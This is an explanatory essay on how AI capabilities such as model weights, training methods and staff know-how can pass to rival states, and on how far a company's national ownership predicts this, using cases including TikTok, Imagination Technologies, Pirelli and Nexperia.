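# National Ownership of Frontier AI Companies and the Transfer of Capabilities to Rival States

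## What counts as a transfer, and what gives an AI company a nationality?

A frontier AI company trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Governments regard these companies' capabilities as national assets and want to keep them from rival states. The United States and China each see the other as the main rival. Both often judge the risk a company poses by its nationality, which they base on where it is registered, where its managers work, or who owns its shares.

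An AI company can lose a capability when someone copies a file, an engineer changes jobs, or a customer buys a subscription. It is an open question whether the company's nationality, a legal and political label, helps to predict such losses. Answering it requires one set of concepts for how AI capabilities are transferred and another for how law and politics assign a company to a country.

### What can leave a company

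A capability transfer is any event after which a foreign state or company can do something with AI that it could not do before. This includes both lawful sales and theft, but not foreign investment that gives the shareholder dividends and no knowledge of the technology.

The most compact form of transfer is a copy of the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, train it further and remove restrictions that its makers built in. The original company cannot recall the copy.

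Access to a running model gives a customer less than a copy of its weights would. The customer sends requests over the internet and receives answers, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can monitor the traffic, refuse requests and close the account. A foreign laboratory or army that uses a model this way still gains a capability while its account stays open.

Training methods are the knowledge used to make the next model: code, recipes for preparing data, and the results of experiments, including failures that a newcomer would otherwise have to repeat. Much of this knowledge is never written down, so capabilities can also be transferred when staff move. Weights give the recipient a single model from a certain date, while methods and people who know how to apply them give it a chance of keeping up.

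Transferring computing power doesn't transfer knowledge, but computing power limits what a recipient can do with everything else it obtains. A state with stolen model weights and few chips can serve a handful of users but will struggle to serve a ministry. Chips can be shipped across a border, or a foreign customer can rent them remotely, in which case only the customer's work crosses the border.

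### The routes

Buying the company is the most complete way to transfer its capabilities. The buyer gets the weights, code and contracts at once, along with the staff for as long as they stay, and can move any of it to its own country unless a law prevents this. A purchase is also conspicuous, because it requires signatures and often a government's approval.

The second possibility is that an investor learns from the company as an owner, which does not require buying all of it. A shareholder with a board seat or a right to information may see technical plans, test results or code, and a large shareholder can press for joint projects with its own laboratories. *Corporate National Identity* (Milhaupt, Pargendler and Puchniak, 2026) points to a 2018 reform of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Since the reform,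 CFIUS can examine stakes that confer no control if they give a foreign investor access to material technical information, or a part in substantive decisions, in connection with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

In a sale, the company itself supplies the capability for money, through a subscription, API access or a licence to use a model. Some sales need an export licence, which means the home government consents to the transfer. Ordinary sales don't need one, and officials may never learn of them.

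Distillation starts from such a sale. A customer collects a large number of a model's outputs and trains another model on them, so that the new model gains some of the first model's abilities. The customer never obtains the weights, and may break the seller's terms of use even while paying for every request.

Theft is the copying of weights, code or documents without permission. The thief may be an outside intruder, an employee with a legitimate account, or the two working together. Because the company still has its own copy, it may not notice the theft for a long time.

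Engineers who leave a company usually break no law by taking their experience with them, but taking documents is theft. Legislators draw the line between the two in different places. Taiwan draws it strictly for designated core technologies. According to Milhaupt and colleagues, its enhanced criminal penalties also apply outside Taiwan and cover transfer to foreign actors through employment.

A company can also transfer a capability by publishing a paper that describes a method, or by releasing an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Everyone, including the rival state, gets the capability at the same time, and the company cannot take it back.

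### Ownership, domicile and jurisdiction

Ownership concerns shares and votes. Most large companies are owned through a chain of other companies, with an ultimate parent at the top. The beneficial owners are the people or states that ultimately hold or control the shares, even if the shares are registered to someone else. Domicile is the country where a company is incorporated or has its headquarters, and these may be two different countries. Jurisdiction is a state's power to make and enforce rules for a company, its staff and its assets, whether or not the state owns any shares.

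Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which supplies advanced chips to the United States, Europe and much of Asia, shows that a company can have extensive foreign ownership and remain under its home state's jurisdiction. According to Milhaupt and colleagues, foreigners make up about 70% of its investors and six of its ten directors. The company still needs the Taiwanese government's approval before it enters a joint venture abroad.

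Jurisdictions also overlap. If a firm has engineers in Beijing and servers in California, China and the United States each have authority over at least the people and machines within their borders. Neither government needs the other's permission to use that authority, and registering the parent company in the Caribbean does not remove it.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), draws a related distinction between financial and technological participation. A government can let foreign capital in and still bar the company from sharing controlled technology with the investor. This arrangement depends on knowing who the investor is, but she points out that many companies registered in the United States have institutional shareholders whose ultimate beneficiaries are hard to trace. Private equity firms also do not have to disclose their investors. She therefore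 calls corporate nationality "only partial reassurance". Her opinion article offers no case in which a hidden investor obtained a technology, but the difficulty of tracing owners still affects any rule that depends on ownership.

No test of nationality measures a company's security, which consists of the access rights, staff vetting, monitoring and locked rooms that determine whether someone can copy the weights. Two companies with the same owner and domicile may differ greatly in security, and a company can improve its security without a change of shareholders.

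### Five tests of a company's nationality

A company can have several nationalities at once, because courts and agencies determine nationality for different purposes, including taxation, diplomatic protection, investment treaty coverage and constitutional rights, and do not all use the same test. Private bodies have their own tests too. The committee that manages the S&P 500, an index open only to "U.S. companies", considers where a company is incorporated, headquartered and listed, and in doubtful cases how investors perceive it. The committee has admitted Accenture and Garmin, which are incorporated in Ireland and Switzerland respectively.

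*Incorporation.* The simplest test assigns a company to the country under whose law it is registered. It is mainly used to settle which company law governs the relations between directors, shareholders and the firm, and its result is certain because anyone can consult the register. The International Court of Justice relied on it in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, when it refused to let Belgium claim compensation for a Canadian company that Belgians controlled. Because only registration matters, a company can easily change its nationality under this test. Shein, a fast-fashion firm founded in Nanjing, placed itself under a Cayman Islands parent in 2019. States sometimes resist such arrangements. Chinese regulators reportedly want domestic companies that list their shares in Hong Kong to incorporate there or on the mainland, which would rule out the Cayman holding companies that Chinese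 technology firms have long used to raise foreign money.

*Real seat.* Many continental European countries have traditionally looked instead to the place from which managers run the business. American federal courts use a version of this test, alongside the state of incorporation, to decide whether they may hear a dispute. In 2010 the U.S. Supreme Court located the seat at the "nerve center" from which senior officers direct the company, usually its headquarters. The test covers firms that are run from one place but registered in another as a formality. Changing the result is harder under this test because the company has to move people and offices, though Milhaupt and colleagues judge that this burden is often bearable. Shein, for example, moved its management and intellectual property to Singapore while its suppliers' workshops stayed around Guangzhou.

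*Control through votes.* In wartime, and in industries that a state wants to reserve for its own citizens, courts and legislators judge a company's nationality by who controls it. In the classic case, from 1916, the House of Lords had to decide whether an English tyre company counted as an enemy under the ban on trading with the enemy. Its directors and nearly all its shareholders were German. English law normally based a company's nationality on where it was incorporated, but for this statute the judges looked at who controlled it. A later British court denied the benefits of a film quota to a British company because Americans owned 90% of it.

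A company can change the nationality it is assigned by selling shares or by giving some shares more votes than others. Its controlling shareholder can also change it alone, by changing citizenship. Xu Yangtian, Shein's founder, holds about 37% of its Cayman parent and became a citizen of Singapore. Under a strict control test, his new citizenship changed the company's nationality even though no shares were transferred.

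*Data location.* Milhaupt and colleagues see a newer test emerging in recent disputes, which they call the "data seat": officials assign a company to a country according to where its data are stored and who can access them. The test is meant to detect flows of information that shareholder registers don't show. They admit that the term covers several kinds of rule. Some, most prominently the European Union's data protection regulation, attach consequences to where data are stored. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 and China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 impose duties on companies through corporate affiliation or control, wherever the servers are. Other rules treat a flow of data, or joint work on an algorithm, as a sign of foreign control in itself.

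A company can change where it stores information fairly easily by renting servers in the country that demands local storage. Changing who has access is harder, and convincing a suspicious government that access has changed is harder still, because an engineer with the right account can read a server from another continent.

*Government influence.* The other newer test concerns the means a state has to influence a company, regardless of how much of it the state owns. *Corporate National Identity* lists legal duties to cooperate with intelligence services, Communist Party committees inside Chinese subsidiaries, and small state shareholdings that carry a board seat and a say over content. It also lists golden shares, which let a government veto specified decisions. Washington obtained a golden share in U.S. Steel in 2025, so the test applies to American companies too, and an official in Beijing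 could apply it to an American AI laboratory.

Of the five results, this is the hardest for a company to change, because the state controls it. A company can close a subsidiary or move its staff out of the country, but it cannot repeal a law, and a government may still assert its power after the company has left. In April 2026, for example, Beijing ordered the parties to withdraw Meta's acquisition of Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore.

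The test is also the vaguest, because nobody has settled how many channels of state influence make a company foreign, or how much weight to give a channel the state has never used. Puchniak himself argued in a 2025 article with Zhou Chun and Zhang Wei that China has a rules-based market for shareholder activism with no evidence of systematic political interference, while Milhaupt has written about the channels through which the Party can influence firms. Officials who count the channels the state could use will call almost any large Chinese company an arm of the state, but they may find out too late if they wait for proof that the state has used them.

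In *Corporate National Identity*, a set of comments on the article of the same name, the law professor Shapira (2026) distinguishes a corporation's identity (who it is) from influence over it ("who pulls what levers"). He thinks the two are diverging and that companies and states both benefit from the gap, because a company can present different identities to different audiences. In 2024, for example, Shein's executive chairman told an American audience that the firm could be Chinese by its supply chain, Singaporean by its headquarters and American by its ethos. In February 2026, its founder told officials in Guangdong that the company's roots lay in their province, and did not mention Singapore. Influence matters more than identity for the movement of technology, because an engineer or board member who receives an instruction has to consider who can enforce it.

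### TikTok under the five tests

TikTok is a good case for trying out the tests because its most valuable asset is an algorithm, the software that picks each user's next video, and because the American and Chinese governments both claimed a say over it. But TikTok is a video platform, not a frontier AI company, and Washington worried much more about China obtaining data on Americans or steering what they watch than about losing American technology.

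TikTok's place of incorporation suggests that it is not Chinese. Its ultimate parent, ByteDance Ltd., is a Cayman Islands company, and its American business ran through TikTok Inc., a California corporation under a Delaware intermediary. The real seat test leads to much the same result, as TikTok's executives work in Singapore and Los Angeles.

Control is a harder test of nationality to apply. Global institutional investors, including Sequoia and KKR, hold about 60% of ByteDance's equity, employees hold 20%, and the co-founder Zhang Yiming, a private Chinese citizen, holds 20%. But Zhang's class of shares gives him a majority of the votes. Calling TikTok Chinese on this ground means attributing his nationality to the company, and calling it a danger means also assuming that he would act for his government. Milhaupt and colleagues find the precedents for such a step in wars and periods of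 high tension.

The data test gives a mixed result for TikTok. The company had stored American users' data in the United States since 2022, on servers provided by the software company Oracle, under a programme named Project Texas. But the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) records that ByteDance owned the recommendation algorithm and developed and maintained it in China.

Government influence over ByteDance differs between parts of the group. Its main Chinese subsidiary has a Communist Party committee. A state investment fund owns 1% of another subsidiary, which runs Douyin, the group's video app for mainland China, and this stake gives a representative of the Chinese internet regulator a board seat. Neither arrangement extends to TikTok, and Milhaupt and Puchniak call what such Party committees actually do "a matter of speculation". But China's intelligence law obliges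 organisations and citizens to cooperate with intelligence work, and the group depends on the Chinese market for roughly 80% of its revenue. The three authors say it is uncertain whether this gives the Chinese state a realistic path to American data or to the algorithm.

In April 2024 Congress passed a statute that names ByteDance and TikTok, declares them to be controlled by a foreign adversary, and bars American companies from distributing or updating the app unless ByteDance carries out a "qualified divestiture". The statute's ownership test has a threshold of 20%, but it also covers companies subject to an adversary's "direction or control", whatever the shareholding. It also prohibits any "operational relationship" after the sale, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm or an agreement to share data. This last condition extends the law beyond who owns the company to whose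 engineers it depends on.

The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025. It treated the Act as neutral towards the content of speech and found it justified by the government's interest in preventing China from collecting sensitive data from American users. Milhaupt and colleagues read the opinion as also accepting the rationale that Beijing could manipulate what users see. The Court's reasoning rested on access to data and Chinese jurisdiction over the parent company, rather than on incorporation, the 60% held by institutions or Zhang's votes. It stressed that ByteDance is subject to Chinese laws that require it to assist intelligence work and to keep its private data accessible to the Chinese government.

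Beijing also had a claim, because in 2020 it had added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of controlled exports, which meant ByteDance needed approval to hand over the algorithm. Washington regarded the algorithm as an instrument of Chinese influence, while Beijing regarded it as Chinese technology that might be lost to an American buyer. President Trump postponed enforcement of the statute by executive order several times while the two governments negotiated, and in September 2025 he declared that a proposed joint venture would satisfy it.

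The deal closed on January 22, 2026. Silver Lake's press release, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists stakes of 15% each for Oracle, the American investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, and 19.9% for ByteDance. CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal with China to avoid U.S. ban* (2026) reports that eight other investors hold a combined 35%. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), citing an internal memo, reported that nearly a third of the venture would go to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors. ByteDance remains the largest single shareholder, with a stake just below the statutory threshold.

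The venture stores American data and the algorithm in Oracle's American cloud, has a seven-member board with an American majority, and will retrain the algorithm on American users' data. TikTok's global business keeps e-commerce, advertising and marketing in the United States, and its chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board. The research firm Trivium China (2026) found the announcement unclear about who owns the algorithm, but cited a memo in which Chew told staff that ByteDance would keep the intellectual property and license it to the venture for a fee.

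That licence is the arrangement's legal weak point. In March 2026, two investors in competing companies challenged the arrangement in a federal appeals court, arguing that a venture that licenses its algorithm from ByteDance has exactly the operational relationship the statute forbids (CBS News, *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, 2026). In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the challengers sued too late and lack standing (Foretek, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*, 2026). Neither ground addresses whether the venture still depends on ByteDance.

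Other parts of the American government have treated the change of owner as decisive. A separate law bans TikTok from government devices, but government lawyers have concluded that it no longer prevents the app's use, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026). The ban covers TikTok and any successor "developed or provided by ByteDance Limited or an entity owned by ByteDance Limited". Techdirt, which had opposed the campaign against TikTok from the start, objects that users still have the same app and ByteDance still has its 19.9% stake. In November 2026 the patent office's director let TikTok pursue a challenge to a hardware patent because American companies now own most of TikTok's business in the United States, Lidgett (2026) reports in *Squires Permits TikTok IP Challenge After Foreign Ties Review*. Both decisions were based on share ownership,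 although the licensed algorithm still came from ByteDance.

### Changing only the owner

TikTok comes close to an experiment on ownership. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the joint venture largely repeats ByteDance's 2023 offer under Project Texas to store data in the United States, appoint an independent board and let American officials examine its code. Fortune identified ownership as the key difference, so the question is what the new owners added to the safeguards ByteDance had already offered.

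The deal clearly reduced one route, the owner's access, because ByteDance went from owning the American business outright to holding a minority stake. ByteDance still kept a link to the board through Chew. The deal deliberately left another route open by licensing the algorithm to the venture, which from Beijing's side is a permitted sale of Chinese technology to a majority-American company. The announced terms give no reason to think that the change in ownership made theft or an engineer's departure more or less likely. A firmer conclusion would require the agreements implementing the deal, which the government has not published. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said on the day of the announcement that most of his colleagues did not know the deal's internal workings.

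We can make the same comparison for a frontier AI company, at least in thought, by replacing only its shareholders and keeping its engineers, servers, customers, security measures, country and laws the same. This separates the effects of ownership from those of location. In real cases, it is easy to blame the owner for effects of the location, because a foreign owner tends to come with a foreign headquarters, foreign staff or foreign law.

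In a purchase or an investor's access to information, the owner is a party to the transfer, so a change of owner could matter directly. For distillation, theft, departing staff and publication, any effect would be indirect. A new owner might spend more or less on security, choose other customers, prefer open-weight release, drive away engineers or attract different spies. Evidence can support or refute each of these claims about behaviour, and they apply as much to an American buyer of a Chinese laboratory as to a Chinese buyer of an American one. The question for every route is whether changing a company's owner, with everything else held fixed, makes a transfer by that route more or less likely.

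## What can a foreign owner or investor obtain from an AI company?

Most shareholder rights concern money. An ordinary shareholder receives dividends, part of the price if someone buys the company, and a vote at the annual meeting. A foreign fund with 2% of an AI company on these terms learns little more about the company's models than the public does, because owning shares does not give it access to the servers that hold the weights.

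Investors who put large sums into a private company usually negotiate for additional rights. Information rights entitle them to regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes to inspect records. A board observer receives the directors' papers and attends meetings without voting. A director also votes and can ask managers for documents, though company law in most countries obliges directors to serve the company rather than the shareholder who nominated them. Some investors can veto certain decisions, such as selling patents or issuing new shares. They cannot use a veto to start a transfer of capabilities, but they can give their consent in exchange for something else, such as a joint laboratory.

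A shareholder who can appoint most of the board controls the company, because the board hires and fires the chief executive. Such an owner can have the company license its code, lend engineers or transfer patents to a sister company (another firm with the same parent), or connect the two firms' computer systems. This is legal unless it violates an export control, a condition on the original purchase or the rights of minority shareholders.

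A passive investor becomes able to transfer capabilities when it starts to receive technical information or gains power over the job or pay of someone who has that information. The size of its stake is a poor predictor of either. For example, a 5% shareholder with a board observer seat may see test results that a 30% shareholder without one never sees. Directors don't normally have access to weights or training code, so even a controlling owner needs an employee with access to copy the files or teach the recipients, and that employee can refuse.

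### Imagination Technologies and its passive investor

Imagination Technologies is a British company that designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chip makers. The private equity firm Canyon Bridge bought it in 2017 for about £550 million. Datenna (2022), which sells data on Chinese ownership, traced 99% of the capital in Canyon Bridge's fund to a Hong Kong subsidiary of a state-owned investment vehicle. That vehicle's largest shareholder was China Reform, which belongs to China's State Council. Ray Bingham, a partner at Canyon Bridge, told a committee of British MPs in 2020 that China Reform had no say over Imagination's management, according to CDRinfo. Its chairman, Tom Tugendhat, replied that anyone with 99% of a fund would have unlimited influence.

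Ron Black, Imagination's former chief executive, described in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) how Canyon Bridge's investor influenced the fund. A normal private equity fund has many investors and holdings, so no single investor can punish its managers, but Canyon Bridge had essentially one investor and one company. Its partners lived on a management fee, which Black estimated at roughly $20 million a year using the industry's usual formula. He said the payments stopped whenever the investor wanted something different.

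Black also said that China Reform arranged to see him alone in a Beijing teahouse, late on a Sunday night, and asked him to work for it directly. He said the job would have been to transfer the knowledge of Imagination's British engineers to Chinese engineers and then lay off the British ones. He refused. Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China* reports that in 2020 Canyon Bridge tried to appoint four new directors and move the company's domicile to mainland China. Black and two other senior executives left. After the British government intervened, the owners dropped the board changes. In a letter to Tugendhat, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) promised that Imagination would keep its domicile, its senior management and most of its staff in Britain, and said it had run no redundancy programme since the purchase.

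An employment tribunal has since awarded Black $1,997,257 because Imagination dismissed him over whistleblowing. The sum, recorded in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited others 3307544.2020 Remedy Judgment* (2026), includes a 20% reduction because he had contributed to his dismissal. British law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, so the award does not establish that the technology was transferred.

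The research group UK-China Transparency accuses Imagination's managers and Canyon Bridge of helping to pass key technology to Chinese firms that now compete with Imagination, including Moore Threads (its report is summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology*). Imagination denies the accusations. The group asked the employment tribunal for the documents in Ron Black's case against Imagination, but a judge refused because it wanted them for research on the Chinese government rather than to understand the judgment (Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment*).

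The evidence that a nominally passive investor tried to influence the company is therefore stronger than the evidence about what technology or know-how left it. Imagination also makes its money by licensing its designs, including to Chinese customers, so some of them would have reached China under any owner. An owner can go further by having engineers explain how a design works and how to make the next one. An AI company would be in much the same position if it sold API access while its owner asked for the training methods.

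### What American investment review covers

Canyon Bridge had first tried to buy an American chip company, Lattice Semiconductor. President Trump blocked the purchase in September 2017 on the advice of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investments. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Imagination under UK government scrutiny*, Canyon Bridge then moved its headquarters from the United States to the Cayman Islands, out of American jurisdiction. Britain allowed Canyon Bridge to buy Imagination within weeks.

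CFIUS, an interagency committee under the Treasury, has 45 days to review a deal and another 45 to investigate it, after which the President has 15 days to decide whether to prohibit it. The committee can examine any transaction that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since the 2018 reform, it can also examine smaller stakes in sensitive businesses if the investor gets technical information, influence, or a board or observer seat. Financial results don't count as technical information, so an investor who wants only those can often stay outside the review.

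The rules exempt foreigners who invest through an American-managed fund, on conditions that rule out almost exactly what Black said went wrong at Canyon Bridge. The foreign investor must not be able to dismiss the fund's manager unilaterally or set the manager's pay, and must have no access to the portfolio company's technical information.

CFIUS can make a mitigation agreement with the parties instead of blocking a deal. The agreement may allow only American staff to access certain data, or require the parties to appoint a government-approved security officer or pay for an outside monitor. Its effectiveness depends on how well the company carries it out. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, for failing to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and to report it promptly. T-Mobile attributed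 the lapse to technical problems after a merger.

The review stops investors from obtaining a technology by investing in the company that owns it. It does not cover foreign customers' subscriptions, distillation, engineers changing jobs or break-ins, and it does not apply to a company whose owners are all American. The rules also leave a gap specific to AI, because "critical technology" mostly means items on export-control lists. A small stake in a company whose models are not on any list may therefore fall outside the committee's jurisdiction, unless the company qualifies through its data or infrastructure.

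Countries differ in how often they attach conditions to the deals they clear. Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee alongside Black, said that Britain now receives more than 1,000 notifications a year and attaches conditions to about 4% or 5% of clearances, while France does so for almost half. Black doubted that the rules were the problem. He said he had warned two MPs and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and that none of them acted.

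### Ownership without access to secrets

A company that does classified work for the American government faces stricter rules on foreign ownership, control or influence. The Pentagon's security agency lets such a company keep its foreign owner if both the company and the owner accept an arrangement suited to how much power the owner has over the company.

When the foreign shareholder has too few shares to elect a director, a *board resolution* is enough. The directors record who the shareholder is, certify that it will have no access to classified information, and remind staff of this every year. The shareholder's ordinary rights stay the same, because they never included access to classified information.

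A foreign owner with effective control can sign a *special security agreement*. The owner keeps a seat on the board, but government-approved American citizens with security clearances must outnumber its representatives. A committee of cleared directors oversees the classified work, while the owner still takes part in running the business. The company also needs a plan for protecting export-controlled technology, and rules for visits and electronic messages with its parent. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British defence group, operates this way. For access to the most sensitive information, such as top-secret material, the government has usually required a separate finding that access serves the national interest.

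Under a *proxy agreement*, the owner transfers its voting rights to American citizens with security clearances, who run the company almost as if it had no foreign parent. The owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, mainly selling the company or its main assets, merging, borrowing heavily and dissolving the company.

Arrangements such as proxy boards let foreign owners profit from a company without access to its sensitive information, and the US government accepts them even for weapons makers. But they protect classified and export-controlled information, and an AI company's weights and training methods are usually neither. A proxy board would also do little about a spy on the staff.

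### Gulf money in American AI companies

The largest foreign state investors in American AI come from the Gulf. According to CEPA, since 2025 the United Arab Emirates has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, Qatar $1.2 trillion and Saudi Arabia $600 billion. These pledges cover the whole economy, and some may never materialise. The known stakes in AI companies are much smaller.

The Emirates' national security adviser chairs MGX, the Abu Dhabi investor in TikTok's American venture. MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in October 2024 and was one of the initial equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture. It also invested in xAI and Anthropic, and the Qatar Investment Authority has shares in both companies. Companies generally announce the size of a funding round and its leading investors, but not what each investor paid or which rights it received.

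In 2024 the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX sold its nonvoting shares in Anthropic, and an investment vehicle of Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund, bought about $500 million worth. In February 2026 Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, said it had invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI. The acquisition made Humain a minority shareholder of SpaceX.

On the public evidence, these stakes are financial, and no known case connects one to a leak of weights or methods. But investors could also gain informal influence. In a message to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would seek Gulf investment after all and wanted it to be purely financial. He conceded that the prospect of money in later rounds could still give the investors soft power, since a company that expects to need them again finds it harder to refuse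 them. Investors don't need a board seat to have this influence, so an investment review that checks only for formal rights would miss it. The influence is weaker when a company has many other investors to choose from.

American companies also invest in foreign AI companies. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Members of Congress had accused G42 of close ties to Chinese companies, which G42 denied. Before the deal, G42 had sold its Chinese investments and agreed to remove Huawei equipment. The two companies signed an assurance agreement, drafted in consultation with the US and UAE governments, on security and on who may use the technology.

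When Microsoft invested in G42, the foreign investor supplied the capability. G42 got American cloud services and models, while Microsoft got shares, a board seat and contractual promises. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that a later phase could involve exporting advanced chips and model weights, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" to separate them physically from the rest of a data centre. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London, which can make a breach expensive but cannot recover a copied file. The board seat helps Microsoft see what G42 does with the technology, but the physical separation would have to prevent its theft.

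### Pirelli: removing an owner's rights

Governments can also change an existing shareholder's rights without taking its shares. Italy did this by decree in April 2026 to Sinochem, a Chinese state-owned group that held about 34% of the tyre maker Pirelli. *Italy tightens grip on Pirelli with curbs on Sinochem stake* (Fonte and Piovaccari, 2026) reports that eight of Pirelli's 15 directors came from the Chinese side. The decree was based on "golden power", an Italian law that lets the cabinet impose conditions on companies with strategic assets.

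Under the terms set out in Pirelli (2026), Sinochem's side may propose at most three directors, two of them independent. None may become chairman or chief executive, hold executive powers or chair a committee. Sinochem may not give instructions on research or merge Pirelli's computer systems with its own. Pirelli must refuse requests for unpublished technical information, or for data from its sensor-equipped Cyber Tyre, from bodies under SASAC, the Chinese agency that manages state companies. It must also appoint a director whose only citizenship is Italian to oversee security. The restrictions last as long as the Chinese stake exceeds 9.99%.

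The list covers most of the ways an owner can extract technology, but it is not a record of what Sinochem is known to have done. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Pirelli* reports that Marco Tronchetti Provera, Pirelli's executive chairman, said in September that the Chinese shareholder had never taken part in managing the company. His investment company, Camfin, had asked for the restrictions. Camfin and Pirelli argued that Chinese ownership was hindering expansion in the United States, which is restricting Chinese technology in cars. In June, shareholders elected 12 of 15 directors from Camfin's list, although Camfin held only 26.2% of Pirelli, according to Euronext's *Pirelli appoints new board dominated by company veteran Tronchetti Provera*. Milhaupt and colleagues conclude that the government restored Pirelli's Italian identity by order, without a change in share ownership.

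Sinochem's side calls the measures discriminatory. QuiFinanza's *Golden Power su Pirelli, il socio cinese minaccia azioni legali* reports that it had offered to freeze its votes in a trust for three years, but that the American administration responded negatively when sounded out. Washington accepts a similar arrangement from foreign owners of defence contractors, so it evidently objected to more than who casts the votes. The Chinese shareholders have appealed to an Italian court (Il Sole 24 Ore's *Pirelli, Chinese shareholders appeal to TAR against Golden Power*). At the end of July they sold 14% of Pirelli to a Czech investor for almost €1 billion, according to il Giornale's *Pirelli, i cinesi vendono il 14%. Tronchetti torna primo socio* (2026). They still hold about 20%, which is above the threshold.

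### Nexperia: one owner, two governments

The Dutch government went further with Nexperia, a chip maker in Nijmegen that the Chinese company Wingtech has owned since 2018. In late September 2025 the minister of economic affairs used a Cold War law to take control of Nexperia's major decisions because he feared that critical knowledge and production would leave Europe. IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026) reports that Zhang Xuezheng, who founded Wingtech and ran Nexperia, was accused of acting against Nexperia's interests, including by placing large orders with another of his firms. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute told British MPs that the Dutch government had also accused Wingtech of transferring technology from Nexperia's site in Manchester.

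In October the Enterprise Chamber, a company-law court in Amsterdam, suspended Zhang and placed Nexperia's shares under an administrator. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which left carmakers short of chips and forced Honda to halt some production. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, Beijing lifted the ban after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of October, and the Dutch government gave up its control in November as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in place.

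In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation. It saw signs that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly and that Zhang, under the threat of sanctions, had changed strategy without consulting colleagues. The court has not yet found mismanagement, and its preliminary findings concern how Zhang ran the company, not a proven loss of technology. Zhang's lawyer had disclosed a plan, "Project Rainbow", to explore selling the European factories so that Nexperia might avoid an American blacklist. By that account, the threat to European production came partly from American rules.

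China's Commerce Ministry blamed improper Dutch interference in the company and said it would support Chinese firms in defending their rights (24 Chasa's *КМГ*). Wang (2026), in *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss*, reported that by July the two governments had agreed to create favourable conditions for the companies to settle the dispute themselves. But Wingtech had turned to the Chinese courts, and in September Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* reported that a court in Dongguan had frozen about 2.1 billion yuan ($300 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and a second firm.

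On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Wingtech says the fines can total €300 million. In one of the claims, it had demanded all the shares in the Dutch company free of charge if the investigation went ahead. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the court-appointed officials may now look for investors in a majority or minority stake. Wingtech says the officials had proposed that it keep the Chinese companies and become a minority shareholder in the rest, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are trying to expropriate it or preparing to split the group. Wingtech will appeal and argues that the ruling has no effect in China.

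Nexperia has in practice split in two. According to the officials, Wingtech and local managers have already separated the Chinese subsidiaries from the rest of the company and now control them. Wingtech owns the Dutch headquarters but cannot direct it, and the headquarters cannot direct the Chinese subsidiaries it owns. In each country, the side that could enforce a local court order gained control. An AI company with laboratories in two rival states could split in the same way, but each half could keep a complete copy of the weights, whereas Nexperia's halves needed each other's wafers and packaging lines.

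### Pressure without shares

A state can put pressure on a company that has people or property in its territory without owning shares in it. It can demand data from an employee, threaten to detain them or stop them from leaving the country, seize equipment, or withhold a licence the company needs to make sales. The legal form of this pressure is compelled assistance, a duty to help the authorities. What the state can obtain this way depends on what each person can access. If an engineer in Shanghai has an account on a server in Virginia, Chinese authorities can demand data from it under Chinese law, whoever owns the company. Without such an account, the engineer can give them little beyond their own knowledge.

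Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law imposes a duty to cooperate with intelligence agencies, but only in accordance with the law, and requires secrecy. Article 14 lets the agencies request that cooperation, and people who obstruct them risk prosecution or up to 15 days' detention. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

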